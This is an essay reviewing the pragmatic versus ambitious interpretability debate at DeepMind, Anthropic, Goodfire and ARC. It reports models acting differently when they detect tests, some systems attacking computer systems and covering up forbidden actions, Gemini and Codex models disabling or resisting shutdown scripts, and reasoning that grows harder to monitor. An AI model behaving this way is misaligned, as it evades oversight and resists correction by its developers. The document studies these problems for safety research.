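Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the DeepMind team's change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They mainly want artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to go well, and they want their research to be useful within about ten years. They now choose a goal that would help with this, then a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to find an aim that other researchers have deliberately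 trained into a current model. They try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes.

One main reason they give is that models now do things researchers could previously only speculate about, such as behaving differently when they detect a test. The other is their disappointment with progress in reverse engineering, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, and when researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts compensate. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is far more to explain than a single prediction. There is no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

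Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this single vector.

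The team still uses some of the older tools, mainly when it doesn't know what to look for. In one project it supervised, researchers used sparse autoencoders to study false answers and came across latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. Changing these latents could make the model invent facts, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues think reverse engineering should continue as one approach among several, and that researchers should judge it by what it achieves on tasks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put Nanda's view more bluntly, saying that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

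### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of detail.

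One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitors that inspect activations more urgent. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and its outputs may not show this.

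These reasons to do something else first would apply even if full decomposition were going well. The team has also kept publishing on components as its priorities have shifted. Anthropic's May 2026 update examined how latents connect to one another, and the June update described a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In October, Anthropic reported that the J++-lens reveals the intermediate results in a model's reasoning better than the original Jacobian lens does. Much of its advantage comes from discarding clusters of activations that give poor readings.

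The two teams' methods differ somewhat. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend about two weeks of free exploration before looking for a task that can confirm the findings. They describe Lindsey's group as more willing to follow its curiosity and leave such tasks until the end. One project supervised by Lindsey began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then noticed that the first principal component of their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as an assistant. After that, they asked whether holding this component at a high value would make the model harder to jailbreak.

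### The case for carrying on

Goodfire's researchers think the outlook has improved because the field had been studying the wrong units. If neurons already have clear functions, as Cammarata estimates most do, researchers don't have to train a second network to untangle the first. They can follow data through the real neurons and test their explanations with many AI agents. Cammarata says the retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood, and reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters.

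Work at Anthropic gives this some support. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow a computation from one layer to the next. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts, so a fact can be spread across them and still be readable.

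ARC's researchers have a different complaint, that the ambitious side of the field has spent too much time partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand those models completely should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters. ARC blames some of the neglect on confusion about what an explanation is. People don't have to be able to read ARC's own explanations, so it calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

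Others object to choosing research by its expected benefit. One reader of the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for, and would have done worse had they considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since the question today is how many people should work on long-range theory and how many on small improvements. Nanda, Engels and colleagues agree that some of the field should do undirected basic science, but expect too many people to choose it because it is more enjoyable.

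*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the ambitious and pragmatic sides. It credits the pragmatic side with testing ideas against real behaviour and data, but argues that both miss something. It also mentions a defence of the ambitious side by Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse transformers with readable circuits.

### Can partial understanding rule out bad behaviour?

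The best argument for full recovery is that it might provide guarantees. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of being sure that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and expresses doubt that pragmatic work could ever offer a comparable guarantee.

A partial explanation is poor evidence that a model lacks a particular behaviour. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, and a dangerous behaviour affects one token in a million. If leaving that behaviour out of an explanation raises the loss on the affected tokens by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001, or 0.0005%. When Goodfire's researchers switched off the weakest neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9%, nearly 6,000 times as much. An explanation could pass a test like that and still omit the dangerous behaviour. Tigges and colleagues also found that their descriptions of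 neurons are most precise for the strongest activations, and a rare behaviour might depend on weaker ones.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues think networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to ignore the messy part or bound its effects. Ignoring it is reasonable for many purposes, but guaranteeing how a network will behave would require a bound, and attempts to prove properties of small transformers have shown how quickly the possible errors add up.

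Partial understanding of a model is more useful for disproving a safety claim than for proving one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models seemed from their answers to have forgotten it. Shone and Dunlap reached this conclusion without a complete account of the models, and examining individual neurons helped them see how the knowledge was hidden.

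Full recovery might not provide the guarantee either. Programmers have the complete source code of their software and still miss serious bugs. Somebody would have to search the recovered algorithm for deception, and they would need a clear idea of what deception would look like in it. ARC's approach could work without a human reader, but it would still need a precise definition of the bad outcome, and its estimates can be badly wrong if it treats dependent events as independent.

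In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes proving that a model contains no deception as a narrow aim. He suggests using interpretability to explain specific incidents instead. If a model put a security hole in important monitoring code, its developers would need good evidence about whether it was confused or malicious before anyone acted. Explaining that one event well is much easier than explaining everything the model could do.

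### Does practical success need an algorithm?

Explaining a model's behaviour often doesn't require full recovery of its algorithm, and sometimes doesn't even require looking inside the model. A DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. This explanation may not cover other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

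This method works only as long as models write down the reasoning that matters, which Lindsey fears they will stop doing. That is a good reason to study activations, but not necessarily to recover an algorithm from them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers had to corroborate these findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

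*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this method gives no way to trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model may make things up. It also argues that if interpretability has to compete on task scores with methods that ignore a model's internals, work will survive if it scores well, whether or not it produces any understanding. This is a real risk, but a task can also test understanding directly, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

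A related problem with the Sonnet 4.5 result is that subtracting the vector might have made the model misbehave for some other reason, such as the vector also containing concepts related to misbehaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this, but they accept that researchers have to check for it. Researchers needed very little understanding to produce the 8% figure, but they need more to interpret it.

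*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but argues that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task no longer tracks the real goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on the proxy task and still miss every model that lies without writing this. Understanding how the detector works would be one way to discover the problem.

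Recovered algorithms have had some practical uses. Chris Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. But induction is one small algorithm, so the example supports looking for algorithms but doesn't show that anyone needs to recover all of them.

### Is the goal impossible, or are the tools poor?

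Slow progress is compatible with either explanation, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they can't rule out that more time and investment would work. They observe that larger sparse autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones had left as error, so the error isn't just interference between features that researchers already know about. The list of concepts may be long but finite, in which case better tools would eventually find them all, or it may keep growing for as long as researchers keep looking.

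Cammarata argues in an essay that the tools were poor, and the retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence that at least one network looked more tangled than it had to be. But better units may not be enough. ARC's researchers can inspect every weight in their 432-parameter network and still can't explain its accuracy. They lack a way to combine many approximate facts about the parts into an accurate account of the whole, and that problem will be much worse in a language model that uses hundreds of thousands of neurons on each token.

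This makes poor tools the better explanation for the slow progress so far, since nobody has a strong argument that 432 numbers are beyond understanding. But it is weak evidence about large models, because some of what they do may have no accurate description much shorter than the weights. No readable algorithm could then exist for that part, though the kind of explanation ARC wants still might.

### Can AI agents do the interpreting?

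Full recovery used to look hopeless partly because it would take so much labour. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, so a person who spent an hour on each would need more than 600 working years. AI agents can now do much of this work. Tigges and colleagues' agents described neurons well enough that a model could use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. That is hard to do by luck, but it only shows that a description includes something that activates the neuron, which may also respond to other things.

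Agents do less well at finding the parts that matter. Shone and Dunlap tested how well selected neurons could detect harmful text and steer models, and in some tests a Claude agent chose the neurons. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Claude Opus 4.7 did little better than chance at identifying influential latents from the text that activates them.

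The most relevant result for safety comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who asked agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents that could read the natural-language descriptions did better than agents that couldn't, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. This matters because human researchers had that data in an earlier version of the exercise, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that some of the researchers' solutions amounted to a clever text search. The agents identified the cause of the behaviour without recovering an algorithm.

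Agents therefore weaken the argument that full recovery takes too much work, mostly for describing components one at a time. The components also have to fit together. If an explanation depends on 20 descriptions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. Agents also make it easy to produce plausible explanations that are wrong. For example, most of the automatic descriptions of individual weights that passed at first didn't pass reliably on new text.

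More labour should help most where researchers can check the answer without trusting the agent that produced it. They can do this when they planted the behaviour themselves. They can also check ARC's estimates against the network's measured accuracy, so an agent could try thousands of methods on the 432-parameter network and find out immediately which ones work. Researchers have no known correct answer for how a large language model reasons, and the available tests can score the wrong circuit above the right one.
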